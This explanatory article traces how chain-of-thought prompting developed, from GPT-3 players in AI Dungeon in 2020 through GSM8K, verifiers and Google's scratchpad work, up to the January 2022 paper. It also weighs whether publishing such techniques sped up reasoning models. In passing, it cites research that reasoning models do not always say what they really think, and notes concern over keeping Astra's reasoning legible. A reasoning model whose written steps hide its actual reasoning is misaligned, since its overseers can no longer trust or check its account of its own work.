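# The publication of chain-of-thought prompting and the path to reasoning models

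## What chain-of-thought prompting and reasoning models are

Chain-of-thought prompting is a way of asking a language model a question so that it writes out intermediate steps before its final answer. A language model is a program that produces text, such as the one inside ChatGPT. The steps it writes are called its chain of thought. Large models get many more answers right this way on problems that take several steps, such as arithmetic word problems. Players of a text game noticed the effect in 2020, and researchers at Google published it under its present name in January 2022. From 2024, AI companies trained models to write such steps at length without any special prompt. These are called reasoning models, and they include the leading AI systems of 2026.

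The history is also a test case in a debate about openness in AI research. Publishing a technique that makes AI more capable may lead to more powerful systems sooner, or it may change very little because others would soon have found the technique anyway.

### How a language model produces text

A language model continues a text that a person supplies, called the prompt. It works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and computes a probability for every token that could come next. The software picks one, usually a likely one, adds it to the end of the text and runs the model again on the result. A paragraph of a hundred tokens takes a hundred runs.

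The model is a neural network, a stack of layers that each do arithmetic on the numbers from the layer below. One trip through the whole stack, called a forward pass, produces one new token. Training sets the model's parameters, the numbers that determine what each layer does. In the first and largest stage of training, the model only learns to predict the next token across an enormous body of text. The result is a base model.

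A person who wants a base model to do a task can work on the prompt alone. Zero-shot prompting means asking directly. Few-shot prompting means placing several solved examples before the question so that the model continues the pattern. Huang and Chang (2022) point out in *Towards Reasoning in Large Language Models* that neither method changes the model's parameters. Anyone with access to a model can therefore try a new prompt in minutes, with no training budget and no data.

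Fine-tuning changes an existing model's parameters by training it further on a narrower set of examples, say a few thousand worked solutions. Huang and Chang name two drawbacks. Somebody has to produce the worked solutions, and the model may learn to handle only the kind of problem those solutions cover.

Reinforcement learning also changes the parameters, but nobody has to write out solutions for the model to copy. The model makes many attempts at a problem, a scoring rule gives each attempt a reward, and training makes the rewarded attempts more likely. Researchers call the reward verifiable when an automatic check can do the scoring, for instance by comparing the answer with a known one or by running code against its tests. Without such a check, they can train a second model, called a verifier, to judge whether a solution is correct. A verifier can also be used outside training to pick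 the best of several answers.

### One word problem, answered twice

The standard illustration comes from a Google paper, *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models*. Wei, Wang and colleagues (2022) asked a model how many apples a cafeteria has if it starts with 23, uses 20 for lunch and then buys 6 more.

Both versions of the prompt contained the same question about apples, preceded by a solved example in which Roger has 5 tennis balls and buys two cans of three. Only the example's solution differed. In the first version, it gave just the answer, 11, and the model likewise gave just an answer, 27, which was wrong. In the second, it explained that two cans of three make 6 balls and that 5 + 6 = 11. The model then wrote that 23 − 20 = 3 apples remained after lunch and that 3 + 6 = 9, which was the correct answer.

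No way of adding and subtracting 23, 20 and 6 gives 27, so the wrong answer looks more like a number of plausible size than a calculation with a mistake in it.

Part of the explanation is that a forward pass goes through the same number of layers whether the question is easy or hard. As He, Fan and colleagues (2026) explain in *Ceiling of a Task*, information in a network of L layers can go through at most L successive stages of processing before a token comes out. A longer prompt gives the network more to process in parallel but adds no stages. To get more stages, an ordinary model has to write a token and read it back in, which starts a new pass. The researchers who introduced the "scratchpad" in 2021 had already made this point. They used the term for intermediate computation that a model is trained or prompted to write down, and they said that a model that must answer in one pass "cannot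 adapt the amount of compute" to the problem (quoted in *When Chain-of-Thought Helps and When It Hurts*, 2026).

In the apple problem, the direct reply has only the words "The answer is" before 27, so the model has to do both the subtraction and the addition in a handful of passes, with nowhere to write the intermediate result. The worked reply has about thirty tokens before the 9. By the time the model gets there, the 3 is already in the text, and the model only has to add 3 and 6.

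The written text serves as working memory. *Galactica* (2022), Meta's paper on a language model for science, compared it to human scratch paper, since the network has no explicit store of its own for intermediate results and its output can act as one. The tokens may hold partial sums, or a counter that records how far a repeated procedure has got, as *Tokenization Constraints in LLMs* (2025) explains. *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems*, by Li, Liu and colleagues (2024), gives this picture formal support by proving that written steps let a network of fixed depth solve problems that it could not otherwise solve.

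Extra passes through a model don't improve its answer unless it writes down something useful. Wei et al. tested this by prompting a model to write a row of dots before its answer, and it did about as well as when it answered immediately. He et al. had reasoning models that anyone can download write out their steps on two sets of competition-style maths problems, then erased the steps and asked for the answer. Accuracy fell by 52 to 82 percentage points.

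Base models don't write out the steps unasked, even though doing so helps so much, and a likely reason is the text they learned from. Gwern Branwen, an essayist whose website includes a long page about the technique, *NN Inner Monologue*, suggests that people seldom show their working in ordinary writing, so a model trained to imitate that writing goes straight to an answer. Even published worked solutions leave out what the writer did in their head. This is Branwen's speculation, but it fits the fact that large models already had the ability and needed a particular kind of prompt to bring it out.

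### Why small improvements per step matter

A second reason for the size of the effect is that gains in the reliability of each step compound. Suppose a problem takes n steps, the model gets each step right with probability p, and one wrong step spoils the answer. If errors are independent, the chance of a correct answer is pⁿ. For five steps, that chance is about 59% when each step is 90% reliable and about 95% when each is 99% reliable.

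The gap widens as the number of steps grows. Over twenty steps, 90% per-step reliability gives a correct answer about 12% of the time, and 99% gives one about 82% of the time. *NN Inner Monologue* uses this toy model to explain how changing the prompt could rival using a much larger network. Writing out the steps replaces one hard step with several easier ones, each more likely to be right. Branwen guesses that getting the same improvement with the old prompts might take a model more than ten times as large. The same arithmetic suggests why small models gain little. They make so many errors on even the easy steps that a longer chain mostly adds chances to go wrong.

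A model can recover from a wrong step if it detects the error and goes back. Reasoning models do this routinely, whereas early chains of thought seldom did, and this is a large part of the difference between them.

### Reasoning models

A reasoning model is a language model trained, usually by reinforcement learning, to write a long chain of thought before it answers. Anthropic's *Reasoning models don't always say what they think* (2025) describes such models as ones that "show their working". Users have to prompt a base model to write out its steps, whereas a reasoning model does so by default, often for many pages. In the best-known published recipe, as summarised in Raschka's *Controlling Reasoning Effort in LLMs* (2026), the model received a reward of 1 for a correct final answer and 0 for a wrong one, and from that signal alone it learned to explain, backtrack and correct itself. "Reasoning"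 here is a label for this behaviour, and Raschka, who writes textbooks on machine learning, warns against taking it as a claim that the models reason as people do.

OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, popularized reasoning models with o1 in September 2024. Less than two years later, Raschka called them a standard part of new releases. Each model in OpenAI's GPT-5.6 family, released in July 2026, had five or six "effort" settings that let users trade cost and waiting time against performance. In *OpenAI’s new Astra model has private thoughts*, Chivers (2026) wrote that existing frontier models (the most capable ones) write their ideas down in English.

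OpenAI's Astra, released in September 2026, is a partial exception to the point above about depth. *Safety experts warn novel design of OpenAI’s Astra model* (Kahn, 2026) explains that data can pass through part of the model's stack of layers several times before the model produces a token. Some of the intermediate work is therefore never written out. OpenAI's chief scientist said the company had limited this looping to keep the model's reasoning legible, so Astra still writes a chain of thought.

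Most of the early experiments that led to these models used GSM8K, a test of about 8,500 grade-school maths word problems that OpenAI released in 2021. The apple problem is typical of them.

### The question, and three dates

Whether publication made reasoning models arrive sooner is too vague a question to answer without specifying which event it refers to. A technique is *first found* when somebody gets it to work, *widely known* when researchers across the field have heard of it and have evidence of how well it works, and *built into training* when a laboratory changes how it trains its models in order to use it.

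Chain of thought was discovered, became widely known, and entered model training over a period of several years. *NN Inner Monologue* credits the discovery to users of OpenAI's GPT-3 in July 2020. Google's January 2022 paper is the natural marker for when the technique became widely known. The date it entered training depends on what counts as training. Branwen judged that training on text containing reasoning steps had become standard by 2023, but the first widely used model trained by reinforcement learning to write such steps at length was o1, in September 2024.

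The counterfactual delay of a publication is how much later an event would have happened if the publication had not appeared. If the event happened at time T and would otherwise have happened at time T′, the delay is T′ − T. Nobody can observe T′, so one has to estimate it, for example from how many other people were close to the same result.

Without the January 2022 paper, the first of these events would have come no later, since players had the trick eighteen months earlier. Others rediscovered the technique repeatedly; *NN Inner Monologue* lists EleutherAI, a volunteer research group, and then several academic teams. These rediscoveries could suggest that the paper made no difference. But if GPT-3 enthusiasts were discussing the trick widely in 2020 and researchers still had to rediscover it, then finding it had done rather little to make it known.

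A short delay in finding a technique can lead to a long delay in training on it. Suppose, for illustration, that without the Google paper somebody else would have described the same trick three months later, in a blog post with a few striking examples and no test scores. A laboratory wants measurements before it spends heavily on training, taken on several models and on problems its staff recognise. If those took another year to arrive, the total delay would have been fifteen months. Later papers that built on the Google paper would also have been delayed.

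Reinforcement learning on long chains of thought may not have been workable before 2024, because earlier base models were too weak or computing power was too expensive. In that case, a year lost in 2022 would not have delayed reasoning models, since laboratories would have had to wait for stronger base models or cheaper computing power anyway.

The delay also depends on how many papers one imagines removing. If four groups are about to publish the same idea, removing any one paper delays it by perhaps a few weeks. Removing all four, as in a field where companies keep such results to themselves, could delay it by years, far more than the sum of the four small delays. The delay also varies between laboratories. One that had already found the technique in-house would have lost no time without the paper, while a rival that first learned of it there might have lost a good deal.

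## AI Dungeon players get GPT-3 to work through sums, 2020

AI Dungeon is a text adventure in which a language model writes the story. The player can describe any scene and type what their character says or does, and the model continues from there. In the summer of 2020, the game also gave the public access to GPT-3. OpenAI had announced the model that May, but direct use required its approval. Latitude, the company behind AI Dungeon, offered it to subscribers under the name Dragon, for what one player remembered as $5 a month.

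GPT-3 wrote fluent stories but was bad at sums. OpenAI's paper on the model reported that it got most multiplication problems wrong. The users whom *NN Inner Monologue* credits with the discovery got the model to solve such problems by making them part of a story. They set up a fictional character, asked the character the question, and had the character work through it one step at a time.

To answer 83 × 42 directly, a model has to produce 3,486 without writing any intermediate steps. In a scene, the player might instead ask a clever character for 83 × 40, and then for 83 × 2. Once the character has answered 3,320 and 166, both numbers are in the text and the model only has to add them.

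The fiction helped because patient explanations are rare in ordinary prose but quite likely in a story where someone has just asked a wise character for one. Casting a character as an expert did not always work. One AI Dungeon user introduced several mathematicians and tried to teach them to tell balanced parentheses from unbalanced ones, but found them hopeless at it.

### The earliest records

Branwen's website has a directory called "inner monologue (AI)", which lists links on the subject in date order. Its first entries about GPT-3 are three anonymous items from 2020, two of them labelled as coming from /vg/, a video-game board on the message site 4chan. In one, players talk to Holo, the "wise wolf" of a Japanese fantasy series. Another is a screenshot of arithmetic done in a scenario with Lilly, a character from the romance game *Katawa Shoujo*. 4chan automatically deletes old threads,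 so these exchanges survive only where somebody copied them.

On 17 July 2020, a Twitter user called kleptid posted twice about getting GPT-3 to work through sums in written steps. The posts went up at 10:15 and 12:12 UTC, according to the timestamps built into their identification numbers. The later post reported that teaching GPT-3 a different method, a brute-force "for loop", also seemed to work. A for loop is code that repeats an operation, here trying possible answers and checking each.

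Later accounts often get the dates wrong. IEEE Spectrum, an engineering magazine, says Google introduced chain of thought in 2023. Nolan's *4chan Users Discovered Chain-of-Thought Reasoning Before Google Did* dates the players' discovery to 2022 and Google's publication to January 2024. AI Prompt Packs' *How 4chan Gamers Discovered AI Chain-of-Thought Reasoning Before Google* gives 2022 for the discovery and 2023 for Google. The tweets rule out 2022 for the discovery, and Google's paper came out as a preprint in January 2022. These mistakes would distort any judgement about the effect of publication. OpenAI's o1 followed the Google paper by two years and eight months, but on Nolan's dates the gap is only eight months, which makes it look as if a published trick went almost directly into a product.

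### Adding up a list

The fullest account of anyone working this way in 2020 is Zachary Robertson's *You Can Probably Amplify GPT3 Directly* (2020), posted on LessWrong, a discussion site whose users write a lot about AI. Robertson used AI Dungeon to make GPT-3 add up a list of numbers. Robertson called the idea unoriginal but said they knew of no earlier implementation.

The method was recursion, which means solving a problem by doing a small piece and then applying the same procedure to what is left. A list of numbers can be added up this way by repeating just two easy operations, removing the first number and adding it to a running total, until the list is empty.

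Robertson first asked GPT-3 to propose the procedure itself. Its opening answer was roughly right, but its explanation of the first step began with an empty list. When Robertson asked whether to take an item from that empty list, GPT-3 replied yes, but when asked how, it replied that this was impossible. It then suggested keeping a running total, and later suggested splitting the list in half. Robertson pointed out that splitting the list would strain its memory and steered it back to taking one item at a time. Many of the good ideas in the conversation appeared first in Robertson's questions, to which GPT-3 replied "Exactly!"

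The next prompts tested the operations themselves. For the list 7, 4, 9, GPT-3 correctly gave 7 as the first item and 4, 9 as the remainder. For the list 4, 1, 9, it first replied that it couldn't find the remainder, then wrote both sides of the conversation unprompted and reached the correct answer.

Addition was harder for GPT-3. It gave 0 + 4 as 5, then corrected this when Robertson objected. When asked for 455 + 38, it repeated an earlier question instead of answering. In a previous run it had answered 483 instead of 493 and said it had remembered to carry, though it hadn't. After an explanation of carrying, it got 278 + 56 and 245 + 76 right. Then it carried where there was nothing to carry and gave 115 + 23 as 1,241.

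For the full demonstration, Robertson ran two copies of GPT-3 in separate tabs. One took the first number off the list, and the other kept the total. For the list 9, 3, 4, 5, the running totals were 9, 12, 16 and 21, which is correct. Robertson twice had to "re-roll", the game's term for discarding a reply and generating another, both times because GPT-3 had failed to answer. One reply also included a stray remark about how awesome it was to build one's own program.

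All the additions in that run had a single-digit number on one side. The last one, 16 + 5, needed a carry, but none was as hard as 455 + 38, which had gone wrong before. The two tabs could not pass results to each other, so a person had to move the numbers between them and decide when to stop. In chain-of-thought prompting as Google later described it, the model writes all the steps in one go and keeps track of them itself. Robertson's experiment showed that GPT-3 could do the individual steps of a calculation reliably enough for a person to chain them together.

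One commenter worried that the most popular demonstrations would be the ones that hid how much the human was contributing. Another tried Robertson's opening question in AI Dungeon and got nothing nearly as good.

The reader who failed to reproduce the result may have been testing the wrong model. The game also had a weaker model, Griffin, which commenters took to be GPT-2, GPT-3's much smaller predecessor. Another LessWrong user, oceaninthemiddleofanisland, worked out that choosing a "custom" game could give even paying players Griffin without telling them. The reader whose attempt failed had a paid account and had started a custom game.

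### From a game trick to a general method

Others soon used the idea for tasks other than games and sums. The directory includes a 2020 post on the technology forum Hacker News by a user called blixt, who found it helpful to have GPT-3 add an "internal monologue" in parentheses. The user oceaninthemiddleofanisland described several methods: breaking the problem into smaller steps, allowing several drafts, having GPT-3 write a plan first, and having it simulate several people who criticise one another's work. The simulation used several people because a single character tends to stay consistent with its own mistakes. The user reported that these methods greatly improved results on equations, translation and code. Attempts at rhyme went much worse. Supplying the rhyming words worked for a handful of lines before GPT-3 went off track, and making it spell out the pronunciation first did not work.

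*How We Accidentally Gave our Bots Their Personalities* (Latitude, 2021) describes how one of Latitude's researchers spent part of the summer of 2020 on a test called Word in Context. The test gives two sentences containing the same word, such as "carry your camping gear" and "sound carries well over water", and asks whether the word means the same in both. OpenAI had found that GPT-3 did no better than chance, but it beat chance when the researcher had it rephrase the sentences before answering. The directory lists a 2020 page by Matt Brockman on the same test with a score of 69%, where guessing would get about 50%. That score came from the development questions, which people use while adjusting a method, so it may be somewhat inflated.

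Latitude also published a general recipe. Ordinary few-shot prompts give an input and an output for each example. Latitude put a line headed "reason" between the two, so that GPT-3 would write its own reason before its answer. Google's tennis-ball example, published a year later, used the same arrangement. Latitude argued that a single pass often fails to use relevant knowledge in the network, and that writing this knowledge down makes the model more likely to use it. The company had also noticed that larger models could manage more steps than smaller ones.

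*How to dramatically improve the reasoning ability of GPT-3*, a web post that cites Brockman's work, applies this recipe to the question of whether a legal compliance tool would be a good product to sell to startups. GPT-3 first gave "yes" a probability of 53% and "no" 42%. When a line of reasoning was added to each example, "no", which the writer considered the right answer, rose to 88% and "yes" fell to 10%. But the added lines also told GPT-3 how the writer judged these products. One stated that startups are usually too small to have an in-house legal team. Some of the change probably came from that hint and would have appeared even if GPT-3 had written no reasoning itself.

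The idea reached the research literature in February 2021, in Laria Reynolds and Kyle McDonell's paper *Prompt Programming for Large Language Models*. Reynolds and McDonell treated a prompt as the beginning of a document. To get a certain kind of answer, in their view, a person should consider what sort of human-written text would contain it and write the start of that text. They observed that a model has no room to work a problem out when the question demands a verdict in the first word. They proposed several prompts, including "Let's solve this problem by splitting it into steps," which needs no solved examples and can be added to almost any problem. Their measurements were of translation from French, and showed that OpenAI's few-shot prompts had understated GPT-3's ability at that task. They gave no comparable test of the sentence about steps.

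### Did gamers invent AI reasoning?

In April 2026 *The Atlantic* ran an article by Reisner headlined "How 4chan Gamers Accidentally Invented AI Reasoning". The players have a good claim to have found the prompting trick in GPT-3. They found it within weeks of the game offering the model and posted examples, and nobody has produced an earlier record of it for a general-purpose language model without special training. They also understood what they had found quite well. Another LessWrong commenter remarked in passing that GPT-3 could solve problems otherwise beyond it by carrying out an algorithm as part of its output, which is roughly the explanation later papers gave.

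To say that the players "invented AI reasoning" overstates what they did. Researchers had trained networks on written solutions to maths problems since at least 2017, so the idea of having a machine write its steps was older than the game. The players also trained nothing. They could change only the prompt, and each new session began with the same GPT-3. The reasoning models of 2024 came from reinforcement learning on a very large number of problems, which changed the models themselves.

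The players mostly lacked a fair comparison, and re-rolling made this worse. One commenter on Robertson's post recommended re-rolling until GPT-3 produced a good answer, then keeping that answer as an example for the next question. This is a sensible way to get work out of the model, but it is very weak evidence that explaining the steps helps. Suppose the model gets a certain sum right one time in five. A player who knows the answer and allows four attempts will see a correct reply 1 − 0.8⁴ of the time, or about 59%, whether or not the character explains anything. Separating the effect of the steps from that of re-rolling would require giving the same model the same questions with and without the steps, allowing one attempt each, and counting the correct answers. Word in Context was a start in that direction, but it tests vocabulary, and the claim that mattered most for later work was about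 problems with many steps.

### Was the idea kept quiet?

The episode came up again in a 2023 argument about whether publishing such techniques speeds up AI. In one version of the story, people who knew about the trick deliberately kept it from spreading. The main support for this is a remark by Connor Leahy, a former leader of EleutherAI, the volunteer group that *NN Inner Monologue* credits with an early rediscovery. Leahy wrote that EleutherAI had made a number of discoveries that it "decided to delay or not release at all" because it thought spreading them could be harmful.

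The remark doesn't name chain of thought or any other technique. Chain of thought may have been one of the withheld findings, since the group knew of it and took such risks seriously, but that is a guess. Withholding it would have come too late to keep it secret, because the players had already posted it on a public message board, kleptid had shared it on Twitter, and Robertson's post had enough detail for a patient reader to try it. Branwen highlighted it on a long public page about GPT-3 and recalls wide discussion among enthusiasts. At most, EleutherAI could have held back what the public posts lacked, such as careful measurements or the endorsement of a group that researchers took seriously.

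The idea had trouble spreading even though no one suppressed it. The first examples were conversations with cartoon characters, posted on a site that deletes its threads. OpenAI controlled direct access to GPT-3, and paying players of the game might get the weaker model. Robertson was tempted to give up several times because the right prompts were so hard to write. A researcher who heard of the trick and spent an evening trying it could easily have concluded that it didn't work.

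### Who knew by the end of 2021

By then many GPT-3 users knew the trick, as did readers of Branwen's page and members of EleutherAI. Readers of Reynolds and McDonell had a version they could copy into a prompt. Latitude also knew the trick, and is the clearest case of a company acting on the discovery. Over a weekend in December 2020, it built bots that commented on a player's move and then scored it. The comments were meant to improve the scoring, but Latitude found them entertaining and decided to show them to players. A Santa-themed bot awarded points for Christmas spirit, and a later one tracked health and loot in a survival arena.

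It is less clear whether the players influenced the large laboratories. OpenAI's work on GSM8K and the scratchpad paper, both from late 2021, trained models to write out intermediate steps, so people at those laboratories plainly saw the value of this. But *NN Inner Monologue* counts the scratchpad as a rediscovery, which suggests that its inventors reached the idea independently. None of the threads, posts and papers described here shows a laboratory changing how it trained a model because of what the players had found.

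## Worked solutions in research papers before 2022

While AI Dungeon players were prompting an already trained model to write out steps, several research groups were training models to do so. The groups collected problems with written solutions and trained a network to write the solution as well as the answer. The earliest of these projects dates from 2017, three years before the players' discovery. OpenAI and Google produced two of the most important in late 2021.

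### Rationales for algebra problems, 2017

*Program Induction by Rationale Generation* (Ling, Yogatama and colleagues, 2017) introduced a collection of about 100,000 multiple-choice algebra problems, each with a "rationale", a short written explanation of how to reach the answer. About 34,000 of the problems were in the style of admissions tests for graduate study. For the rest, the researchers showed crowdworkers five existing problems at a time and asked them to write a new one similar to one of them.

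One problem asks for the probability that two cards drawn from a pack of 52 are both kings. Its rationale gives 1,326 ways to draw two cards and 6 ways to draw two kings, so the probability is 6/1,326 = 1/221.

The network that learned from these rationales wrote a small program instead of doing the arithmetic itself. Each instruction either output a word or carried out an operation such as multiplication. Running the program produced the rationale and then a choice among the five options. The training data did not include these programs, so the learning procedure had to search for ones that reproduced each rationale. Searching for programs that went straight from the question to the answer failed because there were too many candidates. The rationales made the search easier because each new number was usually only one operation away from numbers already in the question or rationale.

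The network got 36.4% of the test problems right, where guessing would get 20%. Three more conventional networks, trained on the same rationales but without the built-in operations, scored between 20.2% and 20.8%. Training on written steps therefore did little for these 2017 networks unless they also had built-in operations. The problems the first network solved mostly took one or two operations, such as finding how many cakes make 120 slices at ten slices each.

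The rationale also came before the answer, which was unusual. Most earlier systems that generated explanations chose the answer first, so the explanation could not help find it.

### How small the steps have to be

By 2021, researchers could start from language models pretrained on large amounts of text, but writing out steps still did not reliably help. In *Measuring Mathematical Problem Solving With the MATH Dataset*, Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues (2021) released 12,500 high-school competition problems, each with a full solution. They trained the largest version of GPT-2 to give either a bare answer or a full solution on request. It got 6.9% of the test problems right when it answered immediately and 5.3% when it wrote a solution first.

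Hendrycks and colleagues had reason to expect written steps to help, because they allow extra processing. They attributed the drop in accuracy to snowballing, in which a mistake in an early line misleads the model in every line after it. They suggested that written solutions might start to help once models made fewer mistakes, which is what happened. But a reader of their paper in the spring of 2021 could reasonably have concluded that the idea didn't work.

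The solutions seemed slightly more useful as training material. When the researchers trained the model without them, its accuracy when answering immediately fell from 6.9% to 6.3%. The difference is about 30 problems out of 5,000, which could be due to chance.

Six months later, a single researcher at Cambridge got a much better result with a model about a twelfth the size of that GPT-2. In *Teaching Autoregressive Language Models Complex Tasks By Demonstration*, Recchia (2021) trained a version of GPT-Neo with 125 million parameters to find the remainder in a long division. An earlier network had scored less than 40% on this task after training on two million questions and answers. Recchia's model reached 81.8% after training on 200 worked examples, using one graphics processor.

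The difference lay in how finely Recchia divided the work. Each demonstration used a grid and recorded three kinds of action: writing a digit in a square, looking at a digit in a square, and making a remark, such as that one digit is larger than another. Removing the remarks lowered accuracy to 60.2%. Removing the looking as well, which left only what a person would put on paper, lowered it to 1.0%, compared with 1.8% for training on bare answers. The written digits by themselves therefore did not help, and the model also needed examples of the steps in long division that people do in their heads.

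Whenever GPT-Neo misread a digit it had written earlier, a separate script substituted the correct one. The method also needs new demonstrations for every kind of problem, and somebody has to work out the tiny steps in advance. Nobody can do that for word problems in general, because each one requires a different sequence of steps.

### Collecting the solutions in GSM8K

In October 2021, Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues at OpenAI introduced GSM8K, a dataset of math word problems, in *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems*. They wanted problems that a bright middle-school student could always solve but language models often couldn't. Freelancers from Upwork wrote the first thousand, with solutions, and the data-labelling company Surge AI helped collect the rest. The writers could use, change or ignore questions generated by GPT-3.

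For GSM8K, OpenAI told the problem writers to explain their solutions as fully as they could, in their own words. Many earlier collections had given only an equation or a final answer. The 2017 algebra problems did have explanations, but Cobbe and colleagues thought the collection was repetitive and badly checked. They had a different worker solve each GSM8K problem again, and they repaired or discarded problems where the answers disagreed. A second check on a smaller sample still found disagreement on 1.7% of the problems.

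In a typical problem, Beth bakes four batches of two dozen cookies and shares them equally among 16 people. The worked solution is 4 × 2 = 8 dozen, 12 × 8 = 96 cookies, and 96 ÷ 16 = 6 cookies each. GPT-3 often made arithmetic mistakes even when its approach was right, so OpenAI trained it to mark its calculations in a special format, and a calculator filled in the results.

Cobbe and colleagues fine-tuned a version of GPT-3 with 6 billion parameters on about 7,500 of these problems, and it solved 20.6% of the test problems. When they trained it to give only the final answer, it solved 5.2%. Some of that gap may be due to the calculator, since a model that goes straight to the answer writes no calculations for it to perform. Even so, the comparison directly measured how much the written steps helped on ordinary word problems, though it took up only two sentences of a paper about something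 else.

### Choosing among a hundred attempts

The paper mainly described a way to pick the best of many solutions. AI Dungeon players had done this by hand, re-rolling until they got a good reply, but they had to be able to recognize one. OpenAI trained a verifier to choose the best solution.

OpenAI first fine-tuned a model, the generator, on the training problems. It stopped after two passes through them because longer training made the generator's solutions too similar. The generator then wrote 100 solutions to each problem, and a program marked each solution right or wrong by comparing its final answer with the known answer. This produced roughly 750,000 marked solutions with no further human effort. OpenAI used them to train the verifier to estimate how likely a solution was to be correct. For each new problem, the generator again wrote 100 solutions, and the system returned the one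 the verifier scored highest.

As with re-rolling, a model that solves a problem only one time in twenty will almost certainly solve it at least once in 100 independent attempts. The remaining task is to recognise the right solution, which is usually easier than writing it.

With a verifier, the 6-billion-parameter model slightly outperformed the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3 with fine-tuning alone. Adding the verifier improved performance about as much as a thirtyfold increase in model size. In a summary reproduced in the *‘inner monologue (AI)’ directory*, OpenAI reported that its system was nearly twice as accurate as a fine-tuned GPT-3. On a sample of the problems, the system scored 55%, and a small group of children aged 9 to 12 scored 60%.

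With too little training data, the verifier gave no benefit. With enough data, accuracy rose as the generator produced more solutions per problem, up to about 400, and then began to fall because the larger samples included more wrong solutions that the verifier rated highly. The marking was based only on final answers, so a solution counted as correct even if bad reasoning reached the right number by luck. Later researchers tried to fix this by scoring individual steps.

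Cobbe and colleagues also estimated how large a model would have to be to reach 80% by fine-tuning alone. Extrapolating from their results gave 10¹⁶ parameters, more than 50,000 times the size of GPT-3. Two years later, *TinyGSM* (2023) reported 81.5% from a model with 1.3 billion parameters and a verifier. The model had learned from a large set of artificial problems that a later OpenAI model had written and solved in Python. The estimate assumed that only the model's size would change, but better training data and a verifier turned out to matter far more.

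### The scratchpad

About a month after OpenAI's paper, Nye, Andreassen and colleagues at Google (2021) published *Show Your Work*, which applied a similar idea to tasks with a fixed procedure, such as addition. They trained models to write their working in a marked-off space, the scratchpad, before giving the answer. To add 29 and 57, a model learned to write the lines in the left-hand column below. The letter C stands for the carry, and the spaces between digits make each digit a separate token.

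| What the model writes | What it means |
|---|---|
| 2 9 + 5 7 , C: 0 | The problem, with nothing carried yet |
| 2 + 5 , 6 C: 1 | 9 + 7 = 16, so 6 goes down and 1 is the carry |
| , 8 6 C: 0 | 2 + 5 + 1 = 8, which goes in front of the 6 |
| 0 8 6 | The last carry, 0, goes in front |
| 8 6 | The answer, outside the scratchpad |

Each line contains everything the model needs to write the next one. The model never has to add more than two digits and a carry.

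The researchers fine-tuned models of various sizes, up to a billion parameters, on 100,000 sums with numbers of up to eight digits. Models above a certain size learned addition with a scratchpad, but even the largest failed to learn it without one. The models that succeeded also solved some sums with nine- and ten-digit numbers, longer than any in their training, and larger models did better on these. Models without a scratchpad failed completely on the longer sums.

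Nye and colleagues tested whether the worked sums helped simply by giving the models more to learn from. They trained models with scratchpads, then trained them again to answer directly. These models did no better than ones that had never seen a scratchpad, so the benefit came from writing the steps while answering.

The other experiments used polynomials and computer programs. For a polynomial such as −7x² + 7x + 5 at x = 1, the model wrote the value of each term and then the total. To predict a program's output, it listed the lines in its scratchpad in the order the computer would run them, with the value of every variable at each point.

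| Task | How the model learned the format | Correct without scratchpad | Correct with scratchpad |
|---|---|---|---|
| Polynomials | 4 examples in the prompt | 8.8% | 20.1% |
| Polynomials | Fine-tuning on 10,000 examples | 31.8% | 50.7% |
| Simple artificial programs | 3 examples in the prompt | 11% | 26.5% |
| Simple artificial programs | Fine-tuning on 400 programs | 20% | 41.5% |
| Programs written by people | Fine-tuning on 374 tasks | 10.3% | 5.1% |
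| Programs written by people | Fine-tuning with 17,000 extra programs | 5.1% | 17.3% |

The 26.5% figure is generous because the researchers relaxed the scoring rule. The prompted model kept using the wrong name for the final value and would have scored near zero under the original rule.

On programs written by people, the scratchpad at first made results worse. The remedy was to add data from 17,000 new programs, which the model wrote and an ordinary computer ran, recording every step. The programs didn't have to work as intended, because the record of what they did was correct either way. Adding other kinds of data brought the score to 26.6%. This remedy is easy to apply to programs, but no machine in 2021 could reliably produce a correct solution to any given word problem on demand.

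Nye and colleagues ended by proposing that models might learn to use a scratchpad without examples, through reinforcement learning that rewarded correct answers. Laboratories later trained reasoning models in a similar way. Nye and colleagues also proposed reducing the reward as a model used more tokens, to encourage short scratchpads, whereas reasoning models became known for writing at great length. Length was a practical problem in 2021 because the models in these experiments could write at most 512 tokens.

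### Thousands of examples or a handful

The chain-of-thought prompting that Google published in January 2022 also had the model write its steps before its answer. It differed mainly in that the model learned to do this from about eight examples in a prompt, whereas OpenAI had needed 7,500 solved problems and the algebra project had needed 100,000. Wei and colleagues pointed out that good written solutions are expensive to collect in such numbers. The same model could also switch to another kind of problem when given a different prompt.

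The contrast is less sharp for the scratchpad. *Complex Problem Solving in Large Language Models*, a 2026 survey, describes it as originally a method of supervised training, meaning training on worked examples, but two of the comparisons in the table above involved no training. The prompt contained three or four worked examples, and the model's accuracy more than doubled. This was essentially chain-of-thought prompting, two months before the paper that named it. The scratchpad paper was mostly about fine-tuning, however, and it used rigid notation on tasks whose procedure the researchers already knew. Wei and colleagues used plain English and tested it on word problems and common-sense questions.

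Google's scratchpad and chain-of-thought papers were not independent discoveries. Maarten Bosma co-wrote both, and Wei and colleagues thanked four of his scratchpad co-authors for helpful discussions. The two teams should probably be counted as one group among those close to the idea in late 2021. The overlap also makes it likely that someone at Google would have tried plain-English steps fairly soon, even if Wei and colleagues had not.

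### What OpenAI had before Google's paper

By October 2021, OpenAI had thousands of step-by-step solutions in plain English, an automatic way to grade a model's attempts at the same problems, and a verifier that scored a solution after every token. It had also measured how much worse a model did without the steps, so it did not need Google's paper to learn that written steps help.

OpenAI's GSM8K dataset contained solved problems that could serve as prompts. Wei and colleagues later drew three sets of eight short ones at random and used them to prompt a Google model. They worked about as well as the examples the researchers had written themselves. OpenAI could have run the same test on GPT-3 when it finished collecting the data, but its paper reports only results from models it had fine-tuned.

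OpenAI may also have known about the prompting trick that GPT-3's users were using. A Hacker News user called it an "internal monologue" in 2020, and Cobbe and colleagues later wrote that they expected the solutions to shed light on "large language models' internal monologues". The phrase is common enough that this could be a coincidence.

OpenAI used the verifier's scores to choose among the generator's solutions, but had not yet used them to train the generator. Reinforcement learning would have done this, and the scratchpad paper had publicly suggested it by the end of November 2021. But the generator at the time solved about a fifth of grade-school problems in a single attempt, and it is uncertain how far such training could have improved it.

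## Google's chain-of-thought paper, January 2022

On 28 January 2022, seven researchers at Google Brain, then one of Google's AI research groups, published a paper on a method they called chain-of-thought prompting. Wei and colleagues gave the same models the same problems with and without written steps, allowed one attempt at each, and counted the correct answers. AI Dungeon players had mostly lacked such a comparison.

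### How the prompt works

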